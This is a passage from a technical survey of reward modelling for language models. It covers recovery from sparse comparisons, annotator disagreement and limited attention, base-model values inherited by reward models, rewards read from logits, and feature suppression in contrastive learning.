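| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins of the four datasets but does better than both safety datasets, which fits its higher connectivity. UltraFeedback does best, with lower connectivity than SHP but larger margins. This pattern agrees with the theory, but four datasets are a small sample for testing an explanation with two variables. Also, HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but is no more accurate.

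The test has two more weaknesses. Its labels come from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so accuracy measures agreement with that model. A head trained on HH-RLHF may disagree with Skywork because the HH-RLHF pairs cover too little or because the HH-RLHF labellers applied a different standard, and the accuracy figure doesn't separate these causes. The connectivity estimates also look unreliable. In theory, λ is 1 when the training and test pairs come from the same distribution, but the estimate for UltraFeedback against its own test pairs is about 0.0009. Since λ is the minimum over all directions in a large embedding, sampling noise in a few directions could easily lower the estimate.

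### Recovery from sparse comparisons

Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with public chatbot arenas, where 130 language models were compared more than 1.7 million times. A typical preference dataset uses each response in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons, and no chain of comparisons links one pair to another. Estimating N unrelated scores would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A reward model can therefore recover scores only by sharing information between responses with similar features.

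Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can recover the value from pairwise comparisons if it computes the score from an embedding of the prompt and response. As the number of comparisons grows, the predicted preference probabilities converge to the true ones, and the estimated differences in reward converge to the true differences over most of the embedding space. The proof assumes that the embedding is known and fixed, that the true reward is a smooth function of it, and that training comes close to the best possible fit. If the embedding omits whether a medical claim is true, adding more comparisons can't recover that information.

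The guaranteed rate of convergence is also slow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the prediction error shrinks as n^(−s/(s+d)), where d is the number of dimensions in the embedding and s reflects how smooth and regular the preferences are. With s = 2 and d = 10, the exponent is −1/6, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many comparisons. With d = 4,096, the size of the hidden state in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it takes about 2²⁰⁴⁹ times as many. Real reward models learn from tens of thousands of pairs, so the theorem cannot fully explain why they work. Their embeddings presumably arrange responses so that the reward is much simpler than the worst case the theorem covers.

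The bound on the estimated margins is loosest where labellers nearly always agree, because it contains the factor 1/[p(1 − p)], where p is close to the preference probability. This factor is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.99. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses with fairly similar rewards, since a nearly unanimous choice gives little information about how large the margin is. Pukdee and colleagues advise seeking large margins, but their result concerns getting the order right, which is easier when the true margin is large.

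Clear preferences also help when the aim is only to pick the best response. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the regret, the true reward lost by picking the response with the highest estimated score. If e is the squared error of the estimated scores, the regret is in general at most proportional to e^(1/3). The exponent rises towards 1 as labellers' preference for the best response becomes clear on almost every prompt. For e = 0.001, ignoring constants, this lowers the bound from 0.1 to nearly 0.001. However, labellers may clearly agree on a response that is wrong.

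### Labels from people who want different things

These theorems concern recovering whatever score generated the labels, which is the target value only if the labels reflect that value in a particular way. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one sufficient set of assumptions. Every response has a single true utility. Each annotator perceives that utility plus a personal bias and picks the response that seems better. The difference between an annotator's biases for two responses follows a standard logistic distribution for every prompt and pair of responses. Because this distribution is centred on zero, the last assumption excludes any bias that annotators share, such as a liking for long answers.

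*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what happens when annotators differ in more systematic ways. It defines hidden context as anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion they applied. In the paper's example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its users, most of whom come from high-income families. These users prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out.

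Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. The average effect is −0.8 + 2 = 1.2, so the assistant should mention the grant. But the answer that mentions it wins only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model gives it a margin of log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. If the low-income users gain only 2 instead, the average effect is −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4 and the assistant should leave the grant out, yet every label stays the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always rank responses by their average utility from comparisons alone, even an unlimited number of them.

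They also prove that the standard method instead ranks responses by Borda count if the data compare all pairs of responses equally often and the reward model can represent any score function. Borda count is a voting rule that ranks each option by its average probability of beating the others. It gives little weight to strong preferences held by a minority, which hurts the low-income students but may be welcome when the minority is extreme. It also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

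Borda count scores a response by its average win rate against the others, so the ranking of two responses can depend on which others are in the data. Suppose 60% of annotators rank A above B and B above C, while 40% rank B above C and C above A. If the data contain only A and B, A wins 60% of comparisons and scores higher. If the data also include C, A beats B and C 60% of the time each, so its average is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 70% and it scores higher than A. The order of A and B depends on which responses the developer sampled, even though the annotators' preferences stay the same. This supports the view that reward models represent only the contrasts in their data.

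Comparisons can recover the target value when disagreement behaves like noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank responses by average utility if deviations from each response's average are independent and identically distributed across responses, and their distribution meets a mild condition. Small differences in taste or momentary mistakes might roughly fit these assumptions. Disagreement about the grant does not, because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about ordinary advice.

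One remedy is to record the context. A developer who knows which annotators judged helpfulness and which judged harmlessness can train two reward models and decide openly how to combine them. Where nobody recorded the context, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model predicts a range of possible scores for each response. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the loss for a pair is

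−log Φ[(μ⁺ − μ⁻) / √(s⁺² + s⁻²)],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A wide range indicates that hidden context affects how people judge the response.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, in which half of the comparisons judge helpfulness and half judge harmlessness. They used jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into unsafe behaviour. Standard reward models scored harmful answers to these prompts above safe ones 52.4% of the time when trained on the helpfulness half, 3.7% when trained on the harmlessness half, and 25.1% when trained on both. The new method detected the mixture without access to the criterion used in each comparison. The share of variation it attributed to the response itself was 0.89 and 0.77 for the separate halves, but 0.53 for the combined data.

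The researchers then scored each response by the first percentile of its predicted range, a pessimistic value. For another version of the method, this lowered the rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without changing accuracy on helpfulness. However, this rule would not help the low-income students, because the worst case for mentioning the grant is a loss of 1, so the rule would still leave it out. A range of scores shows that people disagree, but the developer still has to decide whose preferences should count, and how much.

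### Labels from people who miss things

A second problem arises even if all annotators want the same thing. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are equally good from those that are hard because the important difference is difficult to notice. An even split of votes is compatible with both. Xing models the log-odds that an annotator prefers one response as

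ℓ = η + βΔ*.

Δ* is the difference in value the annotator would see after careful thought, β is the attention they give the comparison, and η represents their default tendencies, such as favouring a confident tone.

Xing proves that comparisons cannot separate these three quantities. With a default of 0, log-odds of 0.4 could come from a difference of 0.4 with β = 1, or from a difference of 4 with β = 0.1. With a default of 0.8 and β = 0.1, they could come from a difference of −4, in which case most annotators choose the much worse response. More generally, any proposed values and any amounts of attention reproduce the data exactly if η = ℓ − βΔ* for each pair, so a larger network or more labels of the same kind would not help.

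Much of this proposition's strength comes from letting each pair have its own default and level of attention. Real annotators are probably more regular, and assumptions about how attention varies could narrow the possibilities. For example, if no pair has a default and every comparison gets some attention, the majority is right about every pair and only the sizes of the differences remain unknown.

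Even then, the fitted scores can be in the wrong order. In an example from Xing, three responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators notice the difference between B and C easily but pay less attention to the other two comparisons. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, with equal numbers of each comparison. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, but the Bradley–Terry model gives A a score of about 0.98 and B about 1.11, with C at zero. B scores higher because the model ranks equally compared responses by their average win rate, or Borda count, which is 60% for A and 64% for B.

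The example also shows that Sun and colleagues' reply, that a reward model only has to get the order right, holds only if equally large differences in reward are equally easy for annotators to see. They assume that annotators are right at least half the time and that their accuracy is an increasing function of the true difference in reward. In Xing's example, annotators are right more than half the time on every comparison, but their accuracy is very different for A–B and B–C even though the true difference is the same.

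Xing looked for signs of such inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. Removing ties and rare pairings left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Circular patterns, which no single score per model can reproduce, made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and a result this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The excess is real but small, since the best single score lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result. Uneven attention may not be the cause, because the votes combine many people and prompts.

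The small misfit is little evidence of whether the scores track the target value, because some errors leave no circular pattern. If every annotator gives a bonus to answers in a familiar format, and attention is otherwise constant, the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, with the bonus included in the score. A good fit shows that one number can summarise the labels, but that number may still include a shared bias.

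Additional measurements, such as response times, can supply information that the labels lack. Xing analysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice contained 0.0001 bits of information about how much closer one bar was, while the response time contained 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Annotation platforms could record response times too, although the time someone takes to compare two long answers also depends on their length.

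The alternative is to help annotators notice more. In Xing's model, when attention β is low, the information a label gives about the true difference is proportional to β². A tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many labels, and labels given with no attention provide no information, however many are collected. Tools that check facts or point out errors would help to the extent that they raise β on the comparisons that matter.

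### Advantage mistaken for reward

Labels can also be accurate judgements of something other than reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks in which people compare short segments of an agent's behaviour. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the segment that collects more reward. Suppose that each step gives a reward of −1, so that two segments of two steps each both collect −2. One follows the best route to the goal, while the other leaves the agent four units worse off than it could have been. Most people would prefer the first, because they judge the quality of the decisions.

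If people judge this way, a model trained on their preferences learns the optimal advantage, which measures how much an action lowers the expected total reward compared with the best available action. It is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. Knox and colleagues prove that an agent trained to maximise the exact advantage as if it were reward still learns the right behaviour, so a reward model can guide action well without recovering the reward. The agent may even learn faster, since the advantage shows immediately which action is best.

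Estimation errors make the mistake more harmful. Adding a constant to the value of every step does not change comparisons between segments of equal length, so the learned function may have the wrong zero point. If a loop back to an earlier state has a positive total, the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating it and will never finish the task. If every such loop has a negative total, the agent will try to finish even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues compared agents that treated the learned function as reward with agents that took the action with the highest learned value. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, and in 73 of those 75 runs the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better.

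Directly taking the highest-valued action avoids the problem. Another remedy is to include steps after the end of the task, with their reward fixed at zero, in the segments that people compare. This moves the learned zero point closer to the correct value, though not all the way.

For language models, the distinction matters mainly in conversations. The two accounts of preference coincide if a task ends after one response. In longer exchanges, a labeller may prefer a clarifying question because it makes a better answer possible, so the score already includes the value of later turns. Developers usually optimise each response separately, and Knox and colleagues point out that this is correct if the score is an advantage. Adding up the scores over a conversation would be riskier, because the prompt-only shift, which is harmless for a single response, would make longer conversations look better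 or worse, and the comparisons don't determine where to set the zero.

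## The view that pretraining fills in what comparisons leave open

A reward model also scores responses that the comparisons leave unconnected, but the recovery theorems give no guarantee for those responses. According to the pretraining view, these scores depend largely on the base model.

In the earlier example with overlapping features, neither the labellers nor the developer chose the reward model's preference for safer responses. It arose only because the safety direction overlapped with the correctness direction in the base model. A base model with the opposite overlap would reach the same training loss on the same pairs, but its reward model would favour less safe responses.

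Christian and colleagues also argue from scale, since pretraining data exceed preference data by many orders of magnitude. Scale alone proves little, because swapping the labels on 1,000 LMArena pairs undid most of a reward model's preference for unsafe responses. A small dataset can therefore strongly affect the contrasts it contains, and the base model should matter most for contrasts that are missing or rare in it.

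### What a good base model contributes

*Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) points out that developers build reward models from language models because these already have the understanding of meaning that scoring requires. A network with random initial weights would have to learn that understanding from the preference pairs.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues measured how much the base model matters when the comparisons stay the same. They turned 40 chat models into reward models using one preference dataset, HelpSteer2, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. They then tested the reward models on RewardBench, which contains about 3,000 pairs. Replacing a Llama 3 model with the best model of similar size improved the score by 3% to 14%.

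They also compared versions of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model from different stages of training. A reward model built on the pretrained version scored 72.9%, while one built on a version that had also had supervised fine-tuning on example answers scored 84.2%. Accuracy on ordinary chat rose only from 93.9% to 95.3%, but accuracy on safety rose from 64.7% to 84.9%. Since both reward models learned from the same comparisons, the gain in safety came from the earlier fine-tuning.

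*GRAM* (2025) adds a stage of training on unlabelled data before the reward model learns from preferences. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model, this raised average RewardBench accuracy by 11.0 points over a standard discriminative reward model. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) trained classifiers on the hidden states of general language models and found that these states contain usable reward signals. Language models thus seem to represent some notion of quality before preference training begins.

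These benchmarks have agreed right answers, so a better base model is an advantage. Relying on the base model is harder to defend on questions of value, where a developer may not know what it has supplied to the reward model.

### Exhaustive token search

Christian and colleagues looked for inherited values with exhaustive token search, a method from their earlier work. Tokens are the words and word fragments that make up a language model's fixed vocabulary. The researchers give a reward model a value-laden prompt, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and score every token in the vocabulary as a complete response. They then examine the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. Because the search covers every token, it is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token response, which sampling could miss. All the responses answer the same prompt, so the prompt-only shift does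 not affect their ranking.

In the earlier work, the choice between Llama and Gemma as base model explained 27% of the variance among the token rankings of ten reward models. One developer trained two of these models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom".

### Ten reward models from two families

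The newer study measured such differences with word lists that psychologists had validated. The lists contain agency words, such as "success" and "skills", which concern achieving individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships with others. The researchers had ten leading reward models rank 263 of these words as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing, in varied wording, and half for the worst.

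When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The group averages differed by 0.40–0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the ranks were normally distributed, a randomly drawn rank from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

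The preferences are relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

The reversal on negative prompts matters because a model might give certain words high scores whatever the question. A second word list, covering five moral foundations, shows that this happens. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based models did, both as the best thing and as the worst thing. This looks more like a tendency to score those words highly than an evaluation of authority. For care words, the difference between the models did reverse, as it had for agency and communion words.

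The Gemma-based and Llama-based models also differed in size, preference data and training methods. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the six Llama-based models had more than 8 billion. The survey therefore does not establish that the base model caused the difference in results.

### The same split in the base models

If the reward models inherited the difference, it should already be present in the language models they came from. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 of the nouns as answers to the same prompts. The same split appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions.

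They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. Rearranging the formula for the ideal policy under the penalised objective gives

r(x, y) = β log [π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)] + c(x),

where π₁ is the starting model and π₂ the trained one. For any two language models, this formula defines the reward that would turn the first into the second, even if nobody ever trained one from the other.

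In practice, the tokens with the largest ratios are ones that both models almost never produce. A meaningless token whose probability rises from 10⁻¹² in the first model to 10⁻⁶ in the second has a log ratio of 13.8, while a word whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.6 has a log ratio of only 1.79. To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability in the two models. The word then scores 0.63 and the meaningless token about 0.000007. To test the weighted score, they fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten authority words, and the score ranked all ten highest.

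The reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B scored the token "Freedom" highest and "Love" second from last, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size.

This evidence doesn't show how the preference reaches the reward model. In a reward model with a scalar head, the head replaces the layer that produced the word probabilities, so the preference can carry over only through the hidden states. Christian and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work on model internals.

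### Training different base models on the same pairs

The most direct evidence comes from reward models that the team trained themselves. They started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B IT and used the same pairs, loss and hyperparameters for both. They trained on Skywork, which has about 77,000 pairs, and on subsets of Unified Feedback with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. Every 1,000 training steps, they saved each model and ranked the whole vocabulary again.

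On Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the first four, and then stabilised, although training continued to step 9,578. As it narrowed, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its score for "families" and lowered its score for "decision". The comparisons evidently carried some information about these values, as the recovery answer predicts.

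Training kept changing the models after the gap stabilised. For the Llama-based model, the rank correlation between step 4,000 and the end of training was about 0.75, so roughly one in eight pairs of tokens changed order over that period. These later changes did not bring the two models closer on agency and communion.

More data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, and the source of the data made little difference. It took about 100,000 pairs, but this is a rough estimate from a few training runs and two base models. The runs used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Training the whole network might remove more of what the base model supplied.

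A third base model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, did not follow the pattern. Its reward model preferred communion even more strongly than Gemma's did. On Skywork, its gap with the Llama-based model seemed to widen and was still there after training on 106,000 pairs.

The researchers also found a large gap when they examined existing Llama- and Gemma-based models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. However, these models keep the base model's original output layer, and their training includes a penalty that preserves their ability to generate text. This may protect the inherited preferences, so the result is poor evidence that the gap would remain after ordinary training on 630,000 pairs.

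### What one-word answers can show

Preference datasets consist mostly of full answers to practical requests. A one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever is unlike anything in them, so the comparisons constrain its score only weakly. This makes exhaustive token search a good test of the claim that the base model determines scores where the comparisons provide little information. For the same reason, the results cannot show how much the base model affects scores for ordinary responses. Two reward models could rank "Love" and "Freedom" differently and still rank nearly all the answers a chatbot would write in the same order.

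Christian and colleagues reply that they found similar patterns when they used an optimisation method from jailbreak research to search for high-scoring responses of roughly two to nine tokens. But strings found this way are also unlike the training responses. A better test would use questions on which people want advice, such as whether to move for a job, and compare two full answers of equal quality to each, one stressing achievement and the other relationships. If reward models trained on the same comparisons still preferred different answers depending on their base model, the inherited preference would matter in ordinary use.

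Some indirect evidence suggests that base models matter for full-length responses. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), a reward model's performance in RLHF depends on whether it shares a lineage with the policy. The reason could be shared values, but it could also be that a reward model judges text from its own lineage more reliably.

### Values that survive preference training

Research on policies adds detail about why values persist. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances quickly, in a direction that depended on the data. On immigration, one pretrained Llama model's probability of a neutral stance rose by 0.38 after training on real user conversations, but by only 0.01 after training on a synthetic dataset of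 instructions.

Preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF then changed the stances much less. The chosen and rejected responses in these datasets mostly took similar stances and differed in style, and Bhatia and colleagues suspected that this was the reason. So they built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one response supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supportive responses were the chosen ones, DPO on these pairs changed the probability of a supportive stance on immigration by 0.53. The policies had kept their values partly because the UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF pairs contained little contrast in values.

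The difference between the datasets has exceptions. Training on UltraFeedback raised the probability of a supportive stance on climate change by 0.20 to 0.27 with two of the three methods. Reinforcement learning against a reward model left stances on immigration almost unchanged even with the constructed pairs, which the team attributes to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A policy may therefore keep its old values even if its reward model has learned the new contrast.

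The study also shows that "pretraining" is too narrow a name for the source of inherited values. Most base models have been through supervised fine-tuning, and many have also been through preference training. Purely pretrained models already had the split between agency and communion, but the stances in this study came largely from fine-tuning.

No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment with matched reward models. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, a concurrent study of policies. They asked models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's disappointing cake, and inferred how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. They trained all eight combinations of two base models, two preference datasets and two training methods. Values changed most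 in the first quarter of training, and the base model had a more lasting effect than the dataset or the method.

The comparison with the dataset is weaker than it seems, because in four of the eight runs an existing reward model supplied the scores. The dataset's preference labels could affect those runs only through an earlier stage of fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Persistence is also less surprising in a policy than in a reward model, because a policy keeps the base model's output layer.

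### Reading a reward directly from a language model

If language models already contain a standard of quality, developers might be able to skip the comparisons. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives a reward from a language model's logits, the numbers it converts into token probabilities. The paper treats writing as a series of decisions about which token to add, and the training text as the work of an expert. Inverse reinforcement learning then infers a reward that would explain the expert's decisions.

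In the version they use, the first step is to find a function Q that estimates the total future reward from adding each token. The objective for fitting Q turns out to be the same as the objective of next-token prediction, so the logits are already a solution. The reward for a token is its Q-value minus the value V of the text it produces. When these rewards are added up over a response, the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

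r(x, y) = α log π(y|x) + V(x),

where π(y|x) is the probability the language model gives the response and α is a constant. V(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is another harmless shift. The extracted reward therefore ranks responses by how probable they are, which favours low-perplexity text by construction.

*LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the derivation and concludes that pretraining builds a reward function that reflects the logical consistency of the data. The algebra does not support this, because it applies to any text, consistent or not. If a model learned to give a popular misconception four times the probability of the correct answer, the misconception's reward would be higher by α log 4, or about 1.39α. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists the assumption that would rule this out, which is that the training text is close to optimal.

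Li and colleagues also bound the difference between the true preference probabilities and those the extracted reward predicts. The bound is αHε/2, where H is the number of tokens and ε is the largest error in any token's log probability. With α = 1, 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, it equals 2.5. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative for long responses unless the language model is almost perfect.

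The experimental results are better than one would expect from this theory. On the RM-Bench benchmark, the reward extracted from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for a Skywork reward model trained on preferences. On the hardest part of the benchmark, neither beat guessing, scoring 49.4% and 46.6% respectively.

But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained further after pretraining, and the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes reinforcement learning guided by a reward model. By the formula for the ideal policy, such training adds r(x, y)/β to the log probability of each response, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. The extracted reward may therefore include the scores of the reward model Qwen's developers used. Repeating the test on a purely pretrained version would show how much of the accuracy comes from pretraining.

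Another experiment suggests that a language model contains many standards of quality. Li and colleagues gave the model instructions for four domains and tested each version on preferences from all four. With instructions for academic writing, the extracted reward predicted academic preferences 76.9% of the time. With instructions for entertainment, its accuracy on the same preferences fell to 30.4%, well below chance. In an ordinary reward model, the comparisons could select among these standards. A few thousand pairs might be enough to select a standard that the base model already represents, even if a model could never learn that standard from those pairs alone.

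## Which feature is learned when several separate the pairs

Correct answers are often longer, better formatted and more confident than wrong ones, so several features may predict which member of a pair the labeller chose. If the contrast answer is right, the loss is the same whether the reward model uses the target value or an easier cue that predicts the labels equally well, so the model may learn either or both. If the recovery answer is right, the cue loses its influence once the data contain enough pairs in which the response with the cue has the lower target value. Without such pairs, the recovery theorems guarantee nothing. If the pretraining answer is right, which feature the reward model learns depends on which one the base model already represents more strongly.

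Researchers have studied this competition between features in ordinary supervised learning and in contrastive learning, which trains networks on unlabelled data with a loss closely related to the one used to train reward models.

### The same loss in contrastive learning

In the usual set-up for images, a developer takes a picture, the anchor, and makes an altered copy of it, the positive. Other pictures serve as negatives. A network called an encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, and training makes the anchor's list more similar to the positive's than to those of the negatives. Write s⁺ for the anchor's similarity to the positive and s₁⁻, …, sₘ⁻ for its similarities to m negatives. The standard objective, the InfoNCE loss, is

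loss = −log [e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σᵢ e^(sᵢ⁻/τ))],

where the temperature τ is a positive constant. With one negative and τ = 1, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(s⁺) gives

loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^(−(s⁺ − s⁻)))] = −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻).

This is the reward model loss, with the prompt as the anchor, the chosen response as the positive and the rejected response as the negative. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (Erol, Evren and colleagues, 2026) explains the match by treating InfoNCE as a model of choice, in which the positive is chosen over the negatives. The Bradley–Terry model describes the same choice with two candidates. For language models, *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) derives the DPO loss as the two-response case of an InfoNCE loss.

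Shortcuts are less likely to work when there are more negatives. If pictures come in ten equally common colours, colour alone distinguishes the positive from one random negative 90% of the time, but from all of 50 negatives only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). Contrastive learning often uses hundreds of negatives, so an encoder usually needs finer information than colour. A reward model compares the preferred response with one rejected response at a time, so a single crude difference may be enough.

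### Why a low loss can hide missing features

Even with many negatives, encoders often use some predictive features and neglect others, which is known as feature suppression. As *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) recounts, Chen and colleagues showed in 2021 that a few bits of an easily learned feature could stop an encoder from learning competing ones. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proved that better optimisation does not, in general, solve the problem.

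They define an encoder as suppressing a feature if its outputs have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. They assume independent, evenly distributed features and let the number of negatives grow without limit. Then, for any feature, some encoder that suppresses it and some encoder that fully distinguishes its values both reach the minimum loss. This is because an encoder minimises the loss in this limit whenever it gives an anchor and its positive the same output and spreads the outputs of different pictures evenly over a sphere. An encoder that represents only colour can meet both conditions, as can one that represents only shape.

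*Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) added a different watermark to each picture in a standard image collection, and the contrastive loss quickly fell to zero. Without watermarks it fell much more slowly. Once the model can identify the positive by its watermark, hardly any gradient remains for learning about the dogs or horses in the pictures. The reward model loss saturates in the same way once margins are large.

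Robinson and colleagues also trained 33 encoders with different settings on pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture. They then fitted linear classifiers to each encoder's outputs to test how well they could identify each feature. The classifiers identified colour more accurately when the encoder had a lower loss, but shape and texture less accurately. On photographs with digits pasted over them, encoders with a lower loss were better at recognising the digits and worse at recognising the photographed objects. A developer who chose the encoder with the lowest loss would therefore have chosen one of the worse ones for recognising objects.

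The choice of negatives affected which features the encoders learned. With easy negatives, they represented colour well but shape and texture badly. When Robinson and colleagues gave more weight to negatives that already looked similar to the anchor, the encoders represented shape and texture better and colour worse. A second theorem explains the trade-off. If the anchor, the positive and the negatives always share some feature, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses that feature. Suppose that red pictures are compared only with red ones and blue only with blue. To minimise the loss, the encoder must spread the outputs for red pictures evenly over the whole sphere and do the same for blue pictures, so an output's position gives no information about colour.

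Choosing the rejected responses in a preference dataset is like choosing the negatives in contrastive learning. If they match the chosen responses in length, length no longer predicts the label and the reward model must rely on another feature. But the second theorem applies only partly to reward models, because their loss has no term that spreads scores evenly and so does not force the model to discard a shared feature. In the earlier linear example, such a feature kept its starting weight.

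### Easier features and better predictors

When several solutions reach the same loss, the training procedure determines which one the network learns. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) analysed linear encoders trained with a loss related to InfoNCE. They attribute feature suppression to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions. They use the solution with the smallest weights as the simple solution. It drops features relevant to the task when the encoder's output has too few dimensions, or when the altered copies of the inputs preserve irrelevant features better than relevant ones.

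Xue and colleagues also studied a version with labels, where all pictures of the same class count as positives for one another. For example, the pictures might show cats and dogs, some of them fluffy, labelled only "cat" or "dog". Some encoders that minimise the loss still represent fluffiness, but the one with the smallest weights does not. In a simulation of this kind, the encoder separated all four groups by epoch 45, and further training merged the groups within each class. A reward model could in principle lose a distinction in the same way, if its base model makes the distinction but the preference labels never depend on it. But Xue and colleagues did not test reward models, which developers usually train for only one or two passes over the data.

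*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's predictivity, or how well it indicates the label, from its availability, which covers everything else that makes a network likely to use it. The paper varied both and found that networks may rely on the more available feature even when it is the worse predictor. This bias was stronger in nonlinear models than in linear ones and increased with depth. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut in images became more available when the patch containing it was larger.

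*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression. The learner prefers the rule with the shortest total description, which is the number of bits needed to describe the rule plus the number needed to describe the labels given the rule. On this view, a better predictor can displace an easier one once there are enough comparisons. Suppose that length predicts the labeller's choice in 80% of pairs and correctness predicts it in 90%. Describing the labels then takes 0.72 bits per pair with length and 0.47 with correctness. If the rule for correctness takes 5,000 more bits to describe than the rule for length, its total description becomes shorter after about 20,000 pairs. If the two features predict the labels equally well, the rule for length has the shorter total description however many pairs there are.

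On this account, the recovery and pretraining answers are compatible. More comparisons favour the better predictor. If the base model already represents correctness, a rule based on correctness is shorter, so the switch to it should need fewer pairs. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks on a partly synthetic benchmark switched features in the same order as ideal compressors. However, their theory allows that more data can do harm by making complex but unreliable cues worth learning.

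### Where the analogy weakens

A watermark can bring the contrastive loss to zero because any feature that identifies the picture is enough. Preference labels are harder to fit with a single shortcut feature. If the longer response wins in 80% of pairs, a score that depends only on length cannot get the average loss below 0.50. At that minimum, the score favours the longer response by a margin of 1.39, and the gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.8 for each pair the shorter response won and 0.2 for each of the others. The pairs the shorter response won therefore keep pushing the model towards any feature that explains them, although some are labelling mistakes that no feature of the response explains.

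Reward models also start from a pretrained network, whereas the encoders in these experiments learned their features from scratch. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that in image classifiers, the earlier layers contributed mostly to encoding the spurious feature and the later layers mostly to forgetting the useful one. Networks resisted shortcuts better when their feature layers came from training on clean data, since the final layers then had to work with useful features. Pretraining on text may protect reward models in a similar way. But a language model represents formatting and tone as well as correctness, so the spurious features may be just as available in its hidden states.

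### Close pairs teach little

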